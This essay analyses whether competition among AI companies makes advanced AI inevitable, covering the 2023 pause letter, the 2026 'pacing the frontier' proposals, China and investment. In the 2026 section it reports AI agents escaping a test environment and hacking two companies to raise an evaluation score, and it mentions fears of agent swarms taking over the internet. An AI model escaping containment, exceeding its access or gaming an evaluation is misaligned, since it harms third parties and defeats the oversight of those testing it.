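OpenAI's founders meant to build AI differently from Google. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails OpenAI has published. But keeping up with Google was expensive. Fortune (2024) reports that Musk wanted to make OpenAI part of his car company, Tesla, because he thought nothing else could "even hope to hold a candle to Google", though he thought even Tesla's chances were small. OpenAI instead set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft.

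The same thing then happened to OpenAI. In 2021 several of its researchers left to found Anthropic, which has presented itself as the more careful company. Musk started a third company, xAI, in 2023. Each time, people who distrusted the leader added another competitor. They may have been right that the leader would have built advanced AI without them. But none of these founders had to start a team, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more teams usually mean more danger.

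### ChatGPT and the pause letter

Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but kept it largely away from the public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", The New York Times reported that December. According to CNBC, executives told employees that a chatbot that made things up would harm Google's reputation more than a startup's.

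Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", referring to Google.

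This is one of the clearest cases of rivalry affecting a company's decisions, because so little else changed. Google had much the same researchers, models and worries in February as in November, but it now had a competitor with millions of users. Rivalry explains why Google announced a chatbot that month and opened it to the public in March, accepting a risk it had been avoiding, but not why it had built LaMDA earlier, when no popular chatbot threatened its business.

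On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and asked governments to impose one if the developers did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter.

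No leading developer announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he did not present this as agreement with the letter. Musk signed the letter about two weeks after incorporating xAI. In July, Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman agreed that AI might wipe out humanity and were racing each other to build a superintelligence.

Some developers disagreed with the letter, so a race, though the obvious explanation for its failure, may not be the only one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A developer who sees no use for the extra time won't wait even if every rival promises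 to. However, Amodei gave this explanation three years after the letter, when he was proposing a slowdown himself and had some reason to show that he had been consistent.

### The summer of 2026

Three years later, people inside the companies were asking for something similar. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change to a series of disclosures. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and it called for a mechanism for a worldwide pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better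 score on a cybersecurity evaluation.

Altman said that he had felt this breach "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training its models. OpenAI was therefore able to stop, at least briefly, while its competitors carried on. However, its own accident gave it a much stronger reason to stop than an open letter would.

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development"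 (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

OpenAI backed the letter, and Altman said the company had helped with its language. OpenAI's statement, quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was as conditional as the letter. The company said that AI might "at some point in the future" speed up so much that the world would need to pace it.

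The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios called this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but it could equally be a stag hunt, since developers in either game would sign such a letter. If a developer later found a way to break the rule without getting caught, it would do so in a prisoner's dilemma even if it trusted the others to comply, but in a stag hunt that trust would be enough for it to comply too.

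### People who left and people who stayed

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that they cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

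Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). He still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes his sincerity easier to believe, though his account of the companies isn't necessarily complete. He qualified it himself, saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors but expected that it might, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

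Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, as did Samuel Marks. Gilman reported that Marks says competition keeps people building AI even when they are worried about it. The three seem to disagree less about the danger than about what one person's departure would achieve.

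Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, quit at about the same time as Coxon. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the company's attitude to the race changed. At first its leaders were not sure that it should try to make AI more capable at all. Then they decided to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance. Eventually they believed that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. Zarkesh thinks the motive was altruistic. People who believe that their company is safer than its rivals have a moral reason to keep it ahead, and any precaution that might let a rival overtake it begins to look irresponsible.

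In Armstrong's model, such people have high enmity because they expect a rival's victory to turn out badly, even if they don't hate anyone. A company of conscientious people could therefore race as hard as one motivated only by money.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published his own call for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

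He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

On the second step, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need help from governments, presumably because competition law stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. If so, part of the pressure to race comes from a law that people passed for other purposes and could amend.

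Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed that AI development needed to slow down (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Nadella agreed too, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Nvidia sells chips to all the competing companies, so Huang had less reason than the others to want a slowdown. Agreeing required very little of the other executives, since none of them had to act until the rest did.

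In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. The company went public the same month.

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a federal law for frontier companies. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also block the training or use of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Under what Amodei called a speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to keep AI from building its own successors in a loop that nobody understands.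 How much a wait would slow a takeoff depends on how much of the research AI is doing by then.

Anthropic also took some steps alone:

| | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Using a new frontier model for AI research | Waits 14 days | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days |
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Every frontier company takes them in |
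| Training the next model | Has delayed it by at least six weeks | No training while safety lags behind |

The first row is about the closest available match to the test of removing a competitor, because the person and the technology are the same in both columns and the main difference is whether the rule also binds OpenAI and Google. If that difference explains the gap, rivalry removes roughly 46 to 76 days of caution per model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) also attributes the gap to the need to keep pace and to pressure from investors. But Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may grow longer, so part of the gap may be caution about a new rule.

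Anthropic's six-week delay is also longer than it sounds. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). More than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who moved earlier. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it shows no obvious sign that investors objected to the delay.

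In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calculated that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can control, waiting 14 days for each would give humanity only 84 extra days. He objected most to the condition attached to the longer wait. He argued that someone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei would answer that he is not on such a course, because he thinks people can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

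Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. Only the first concerns rivals. So by his own account, he would go on building advanced AI even if Anthropic had no competitors, though more slowly and with more precautions.

Amodei also describes a more hopeful kind of competition, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. This probably works for practices that recruits can see and that companies can adopt without giving up much, such as publishing safety research. It is less likely to work for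 a slowdown, because a company that slows down loses its lead. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in front, and that being in front also speeds up everyone else.

### Washington's reply

President Trump's administration became the AI industry's gatekeeper after the Mythos disclosure in April. It did not welcome the September essay, and Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Some cooperation still followed. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and for an accord that recommended placing evaluators inside the companies.

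The November proposals met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was asking for rules that would suit itself (Axios, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, had made a related complaint in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, and wrote that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he did not want the industry to police itself, and he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, was about to sell shares and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

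The charge of regulatory capture fits some of the proposals better than others. A rule that blocks training until a company can prove its model safe could protect established companies with large safety teams from newcomers. An earlier draft bill that leaked from Anthropic would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than nothing. By November Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. The waiting period, however, would hurt the leading company most, because it could not use its new model to do research while competitors a few months behind used the time to catch up.

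As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act is closest to what Amodei asked for, since it would put government evaluators inside companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of the draft's provisions would take 18 months to come into effect.

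*Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. This may improve the chances of a law, though Trump could still veto it.

### The argument about China

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would not join it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that people had opposed AI legislation by arguing that China would "just jump ahead and beat us", an argument he called "absolutely correct". According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he concluded from this in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects.

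Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If each 60-to-90-day wait set American companies back by the full 60 to 90 days, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three new models and a twelve-month lead after four to six. The actual loss would be smaller because the companies could continue their research with older models. Still, the risk of losing the lead is why Amodei always pairs a slowdown with tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, which the United States began restricting in October 2022. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to those chips the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that stricter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

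According to The Decoder, Anthropic also warned that a neck-and-neck race would weaken safety standards, and pointed out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this reasoning, since a longer lead gives the leader more room to be careful. But in the model's simplest case, if export controls doubled both the lead and the enmity between the teams, the leader would be no safer than before.

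Critics think the controls increase enmity. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy toward Chinese AI could start a conflict and is ruining the chances of a global safety framework. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might make Chinese leaders think they are running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report that they might then move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort. This is another example of the security dilemma. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its opinions on the subject as articles of faith.

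Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a Chinese lead would consist of. One country might have the better model for mathematics while the other had more robots in its factories. Building drones also requires minerals, energy, engineers and supply chains, which a model doesn't provide. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same AI will obey whichever government owns it.

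The contradiction is less complete than Bauschard suggests, since Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would also risk losing control. If he believes this, though, the Chinese government has its own reason to slow down. *On Inevitability* argues that if Americans can understand why building a superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese, who have no more interest than anyone else in destroying themselves.

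Anthropic's explanation of why China is close behind also weakens its case. Its paper attributes this to evasion of the export controls and to "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a better one. To the extent that Chinese companies advance by copying American models, they would have less to copy if the Americans slowed down, and the lead would shrink more slowly than Amodei's rule assumes. But Chinese companies also make advances of their own. Chan told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that shortages of chips and capital have forced them to find engineering solutions that get more out of limited computing power. The export controls have therefore kept chips from China but also given its engineers a strong reason to learn to do without them.

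### Cheaper computing, open models and simultaneous results

Those engineering improvements are a good example of technical momentum. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $12.5 million two years later, even if chip prices didn't fall. If one company gives up a project, another can therefore finish it more easily later.

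Companies also publish a good deal of what they learn. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind the best private ones, and most of them are Chinese. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. If every frontier company closed tomorrow, people would still have AI about as good as the best systems from earlier in the year, so a slowdown couldn't take AI below that level. Further progress isn't guaranteed, because somebody has to pay to train the next open model, and a company has to choose to release it.

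In October 2026 two companies reached the same mathematical result almost simultaneously. 3-SAT is the standard computer science problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest cases. Many other results in the field relied on this hypothesis.

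Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

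Ogburn and Thomas would have added this to their list of simultaneous discoveries. A believer in momentum can say that the result was ready for discovery once AI was good enough, and that it didn't matter which company got there. In this case that is true, because if either company had given up mathematics, the other would still have proved the theorem that month.

But someone who holds the competitive-choice view would have predicted the same coincidence. The two companies were racing each other, had raised enormous sums to do so, and were both testing their best models on famous problems to show what they could do. They also hire from the same small group of researchers. *On Inevitability* observes that researchers move constantly between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the companies' methods have changed in step, from larger training runs to learning from human feedback, then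 to synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The coincidence is likely under both explanations, so it doesn't favour either. A coincidence between two teams that nobody had funded to compete would be a better test, though such teams may be hard to find.

### A few companies and a lot of money

Very few people have to agree for the frontier of AI to advance, and they spend a great deal on it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Their plans for 2026 had grown further by October, when Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total would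 be roughly $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025.

Not all of this spending is for AI, and much of the AI spending goes toward serving existing customers. Still, people chose to spend the money. Boards approved it and lenders and shareholders tolerated it, when they could have refused. *On Inevitability* also argues that AI companies have little political power to resist regulation. That claim was doubtful even when the paper appeared in August, given how much of the economy now depends on these companies.

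The executives mostly attribute the spending to rivalry. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. This reasoning is sound for Google, which can find other uses for surplus data centres but may lose customers if it builds too few. When every competitor reasons this way, each spends more than it would without rivals.

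Past choices have also made AI development harder to stop. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market now depends on investors' story about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in the same shares. Some leases on new data centres last up to 30 years. A government that halted AI today might cause a recession, whereas in 2016 it would have upset a few hundred researchers. As with the Manhattan Project, the race has given many people reasons to continue other than winning it.

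### When rivalry is an excuse

Almost everything known about why these companies act as they do comes from the people who run them or used to work for them. "Our rivals would do it anyway" is a convenient belief for an executive. It lets them see a decision that might be reckless or greedy as a regrettable necessity, and it can persuade employees to stay. Coxon told Mills that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China could help Anthropic justify pushing ahead. People at the company could have held these fears sincerely even if the fears were excessive.

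What people and companies do is better evidence than how they explain it, especially when they give something up. Coxon gave up shares, and Anthropic gave up six weeks. Google released Bard despite an obvious risk to its reputation, which suggests that it really was afraid. But an executive who supports a slowdown that nobody has agreed to loses nothing if it never happens.

Congress could provide a much better test of whether executives are racing only because of one another by passing a law that made every frontier company wait. Executives for whom this was true should be relieved and would have little reason to look for loopholes. Those who had used their competitors as an excuse would probably cite China instead.

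## Whether belief in inevitability makes AI harder to stop

When an executive says that rivals would build advanced AI anyway, other people may believe it and act on it, even if the executive is only making an excuse. Critics of the inevitability thesis think this happens on a large scale. They argue that people who believe advanced AI is inevitable either stop resisting it or hurry to build it first, and that both responses help bring it about.

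The critics are right only if many people believe advanced AI is inevitable, this belief changes what they do, and their actions change whether, when or in what form advanced AI arrives. The first condition is by far the easiest to study, but evidence for it is not evidence for the other two.

### How a prophecy fulfils itself

Merton, the sociologist of multiple discoveries, named this process the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail is false at first, but depositors make it true by withdrawing their savings. As Jedlička explains, people respond to their interpretation of a situation, so even a mistaken one can have real effects.

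Belief can start an AI race in the same way, but only if each developer would rather wait as long as the others do. Suppose two developers are in a stag hunt, and each will wait if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. If talk of an unstoppable race lowers one developer's confidence from 60% to 40%, that developer will start racing, and the other will see this and race too. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same talk would change nothing, because each developer would race whatever it expected the other to do.

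The effect also depends on exactly what people believe. Someone who thinks superintelligence will come unless governments act has a reason to lobby them, while someone who thinks it will come whatever governments do has a reason to give up or join the winning side. Critics of inevitability often treat these two beliefs as one.

### What senators and executives have said

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages into themes and found three ideas that kept coming up among industry witnesses and senators: AI will bring tremendous benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect American values.

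William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can read the published algorithms and send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker also said that nobody could put the genie back. Leach presents this as an industry idea that senators took up, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally's testimony. Leach also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but the paper lists eight of the 21 as solely from that industry and three more as partly from it.

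The most important example is Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. Some experts had called for a pause in AI development, but at the second hearing he said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with almost no law enforcement. Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief in technological inevitability led him to dismiss any attempt to slow AI down.

That is one reading of what he said, but a gold rush is a competition in which nobody enforces rules, and senators can write rules. In September 2023, less than two months after that hearing, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most advanced AI. His doubts about a pause may have kept him from working for one, but he still tried to regulate the technology. His prediction was also correct, since no leading developer paused.

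The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the same hearing that human-level AI might be worth at least $14 quadrillion, which he called "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". Russell had nevertheless signed the letter asking for a pause, so he evidently thought people could still resist that pull.

Leach finds the industry's testimony contradictory because witnesses called AI unstoppable but also warned that heavy regulation would hold it back. The claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that the world would get AI but the United States might lose its lead, which was Dally's worry. But a witness who says this concedes that laws can affect who builds AI and when.

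Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, looked more closely at just two texts, both from the autumn of 2024: Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age", about a thousand words long, and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", about ten times as long. Barkett's method was close reading. The essays differ greatly in style, but Barkett found the same four moves in both:

- Each author distances himself from hype, or at least admits to risks, and then makes sweeping predictions.
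- Each presents the arrival of advanced AI as the next step in human history.
- Each mentions dangers without letting them affect the conclusion.
- Each describes a future that seems to require companies like his own, while saying almost nothing about their commercial interests.

Barkett's best evidence for the second move is that Altman summarized decades of research as "deep learning worked". The phrase leaves out the people who chose to fund that research and the rival methods they chose not to fund. But Altman also wrote that "human will" would help bring about the new age, and he warned that people would fight wars over AI if there wasn't enough infrastructure. He evidently thought people's choices would affect at least the form AI took.

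The evidence about Amodei is weaker. Barkett finds the clearest claim about destiny in a passage about politics rather than the arrival of AI. Amodei hedges even there, saying humanity was heading toward democracy and the rule of law "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

Barkett argues that Altman and Amodei, competitors with every reason to sound different, would not write such similar essays unless their position in the industry pushed them toward it. Two essays can't establish this. Barkett had no comparable essay by the head of a company in a different position, and acknowledges that rivals may gain by promoting the same vision of the future. Barkett does not claim that Altman and Amodei are wrong, or that their readers believed them.

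Governments talk about AI in a similar way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from the United States, China, France and Germany all described AI as an inevitable and disruptive force. But France and Germany are far behind the United States and China in AI development, so the belief isn't enough on its own to drive that development. Money, chips and companies must explain much of the difference.

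Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one manifesto from each of three camps: people who fear that AI will cause human extinction, people who want to accelerate it, and critics of the harm it already does. They conclude that all three camps treat the path of AI as fixed, but their own quotations and summaries don't support this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from the first camp, wants an international halt and an "off switch". The Distributed AI Research Institute, from the third, says that communities can refuse harmful systems. Only the accelerationist, the investor Marc Andreessen, wants AI to advance without restraint, and even he wrote his manifesto against people he thought might hold it back.

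### What the public wants

Polls can show whether the belief that AI is inevitable has spread beyond politicians and executives, but pollsters more often ask whether people should stop AI than whether they could. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults, published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. About 5% preferred fast development without regulation. The institute had organised the 2023 pause letter, so it had an interest in this result. The 64% also includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would be satisfied by good safety tests.

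A person could give that answer while thinking a halt was hopeless. The Pew Research Center came closer to measuring helplessness in an April 2025 report. Most American adults said they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. But that question is about a person's own life, and someone who can't avoid a chatbot at the bank may still think that Congress could ban superintelligence.

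If the polls are roughly right, the claim that advanced AI is inevitable has not persuaded most Americans to want it as soon as possible. But the claim could still discourage them from trying to slow or stop it. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether they want a halt, whether they think one is possible, and whether they have ever written to a politician about it.

### Where the money goes

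O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities in Cork, calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability" and describes how it could work:

1. Companies predict that human-level AI is near, and journalists report each new model as a step toward it.
2. Investors put in money because they expect it soon, and researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future.
3. Governments put off regulation because they don't want to handicap their own companies.
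4. Other kinds of AI research lose money and talent, so the predicted kind advances fastest.

O'Sullivan concludes that technology leaders who say nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop *them*. In this account, fear of less careful rivals makes things worse because it lets each company call its own haste a safety measure.

The second step is the most convincing, but it doesn't depend on belief in inevitability. An investor who thought AI would arrive on the same date whatever anyone spent would have no reason to think her money would affect its arrival. She would invest because she expected large profits soon and wanted a share. A company that called AI likely, imminent and very profitable might raise just as much as one that called it certain.

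Moore's law is the usual example of a forecast that helped to fulfil itself. Chip companies and their suppliers based shared plans on the expected rate of improvement, and each invested enough to keep up because it assumed the others would. This helped thousands of engineers at different companies to have their parts ready at the same time. When the physics became harder, belief in the forecast was no longer enough to maintain the old pace.

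O'Sullivan points out that since at least the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. He uses these failed prophecies to cast doubt on today's predictions, but they also count against his own theory, because they attracted money and still didn't come true. Governments funded AI research because of early promises, then cut the funding in the 1970s, and again around the end of the 1980s, when the results disappointed them.

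OpenAI may be the best single example in O'Sullivan's favour, since Altman proposed it to Musk partly by arguing that nobody could stop AI. If that belief led him to start the company, it probably made AI arrive sooner, though without it he might have found another reason to start the company.

### Coming to like what seems certain

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) describes two psychology studies that tested whether people start to approve of an outcome once it looks likely. "Sour grapes" means running down something good that one probably won't get, like the fox in Aesop's fable. "Sweet lemons" means finding merit in something bad that is probably coming.

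In the week before the 2000 American presidential election, the researchers gave a short survey to 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each survey contained one of five forecasts, supposedly by experts with an excellent record. The forecasts ranged from a clear victory for Al Gore to a clear victory for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be, from 1 to 9.

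Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate higher when he seemed more likely to win, even if he was the one they opposed. However, the rise in Democrats' ratings of Bush was slight and not statistically significant by the usual threshold (*p* = 0.07). People who supported neither party showed no reliable change. The researchers think this is because these people cared less about the result.

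In the second study, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in their tuition fees. Some read about an increase and others about a decrease, and the change was either very large or very small. Students objected less to a very large increase when it was more likely, and valued a very large decrease less when it was less likely. Likelihood made no difference to how they rated very small changes.

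Kay and colleagues report *F* statistics, which show whether an effect is reliable but not directly how large it is. One can convert them into partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor explains once the effects of the other factors are set aside. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two degrees of freedom, the formula is *d*₁*F*/(*d*₁*F* + *d*₂). It gives these results:

| What people rated | Effect of their basic preference | Effect of likelihood |
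|---|---|---|
| A Bush presidency | 42% (party) | 4% |
| A Gore presidency | 39% (party) | 6% |
| A change in tuition | 60% (increase or decrease) | 6% (likelihood combined with size of change) |

People therefore adjusted their opinions somewhat, but their initial preferences mattered far more. The effect might be larger if people held the belief more firmly. When the researchers tested the tuition scenario on a similar group of students, raising the stated chance from 20% to 80% raised the students' own ratings of likelihood only from about 4.3 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale.

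*Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), by the psychologist Kristin Laurin, tested the idea in three field studies, one of them preregistered. The studies covered a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a new restriction on smoking in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first inauguration. In each case, people rationalised the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. If people respond to AI in the same way, a system will be easier to oppose before its release than afterwards, when its opponents have begun to see its good points.

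Two of those three changes were bans, however, so the tendency to accept what seems certain could also help a government that restricted AI. People who had opposed the restriction might come to see its merits once it was law. Expecting a treaty might even make superintelligence look less attractive to those who wanted it. The tendency therefore helps whichever side seems likely to win.

None of these experiments concerned AI, and they mostly measured opinions rather than actions. A student who has come to accept higher fees may still join a protest against them. Researchers could test the question more directly by telling some people that superintelligence is certain and others that it depends on government policy, then giving both groups a chance to sign a petition or donate money.

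### Is China in the race?

The belief that China is racing to build superintelligence may be the most consequential one in the American debate, because people use it to reject a slowdown. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government had entered such a race, and that Americans who insisted it had might provoke it into doing so. The missile gap is a precedent for his first point, since the Americans were then racing a rival that was building hardly any missiles.

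China's policy has mostly fitted his description. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI throughout the economy, and it targets more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Bareis and Katzenbach found that Chinese policy documents also called AI inevitable, but a government can think AI will transform its factories without trying to build a superintelligence.

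Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. The founder of DeepSeek has said he aims to build human-level AI, and in September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba said his company's goal was superintelligence. Amodei estimated that Chinese projects were not far behind American ones by 2026, and Jedlička wrote that the Chinese state was spending vast sums on AI research, partly for military purposes. This has made it harder to argue that China isn't competing at all.

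The evidence still doesn't show that China's leaders would refuse to stop if the United States did. A country may stay close behind for commercial reasons, or because it fears what the leading country will do. Washington and Beijing have also managed to agree on at least one measure, a hotline for AI incidents set up in 2026. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning becomes harder to test as time passes. If China does race, that will fit both the American prediction that it would and his warning that such predictions could cause a race.

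### When the prophecy causes resistance

Jedlička argues that forecasts of a technological singularity can disrupt society before the technology does. In what he calls a "social singularity", people expect the technological singularity so strongly that their response changes how AI is developed, used or regulated. They may speed AI up, constrain it or prevent it altogether. In the last case, the forecast proves false because people took it seriously enough to stop what it predicted.

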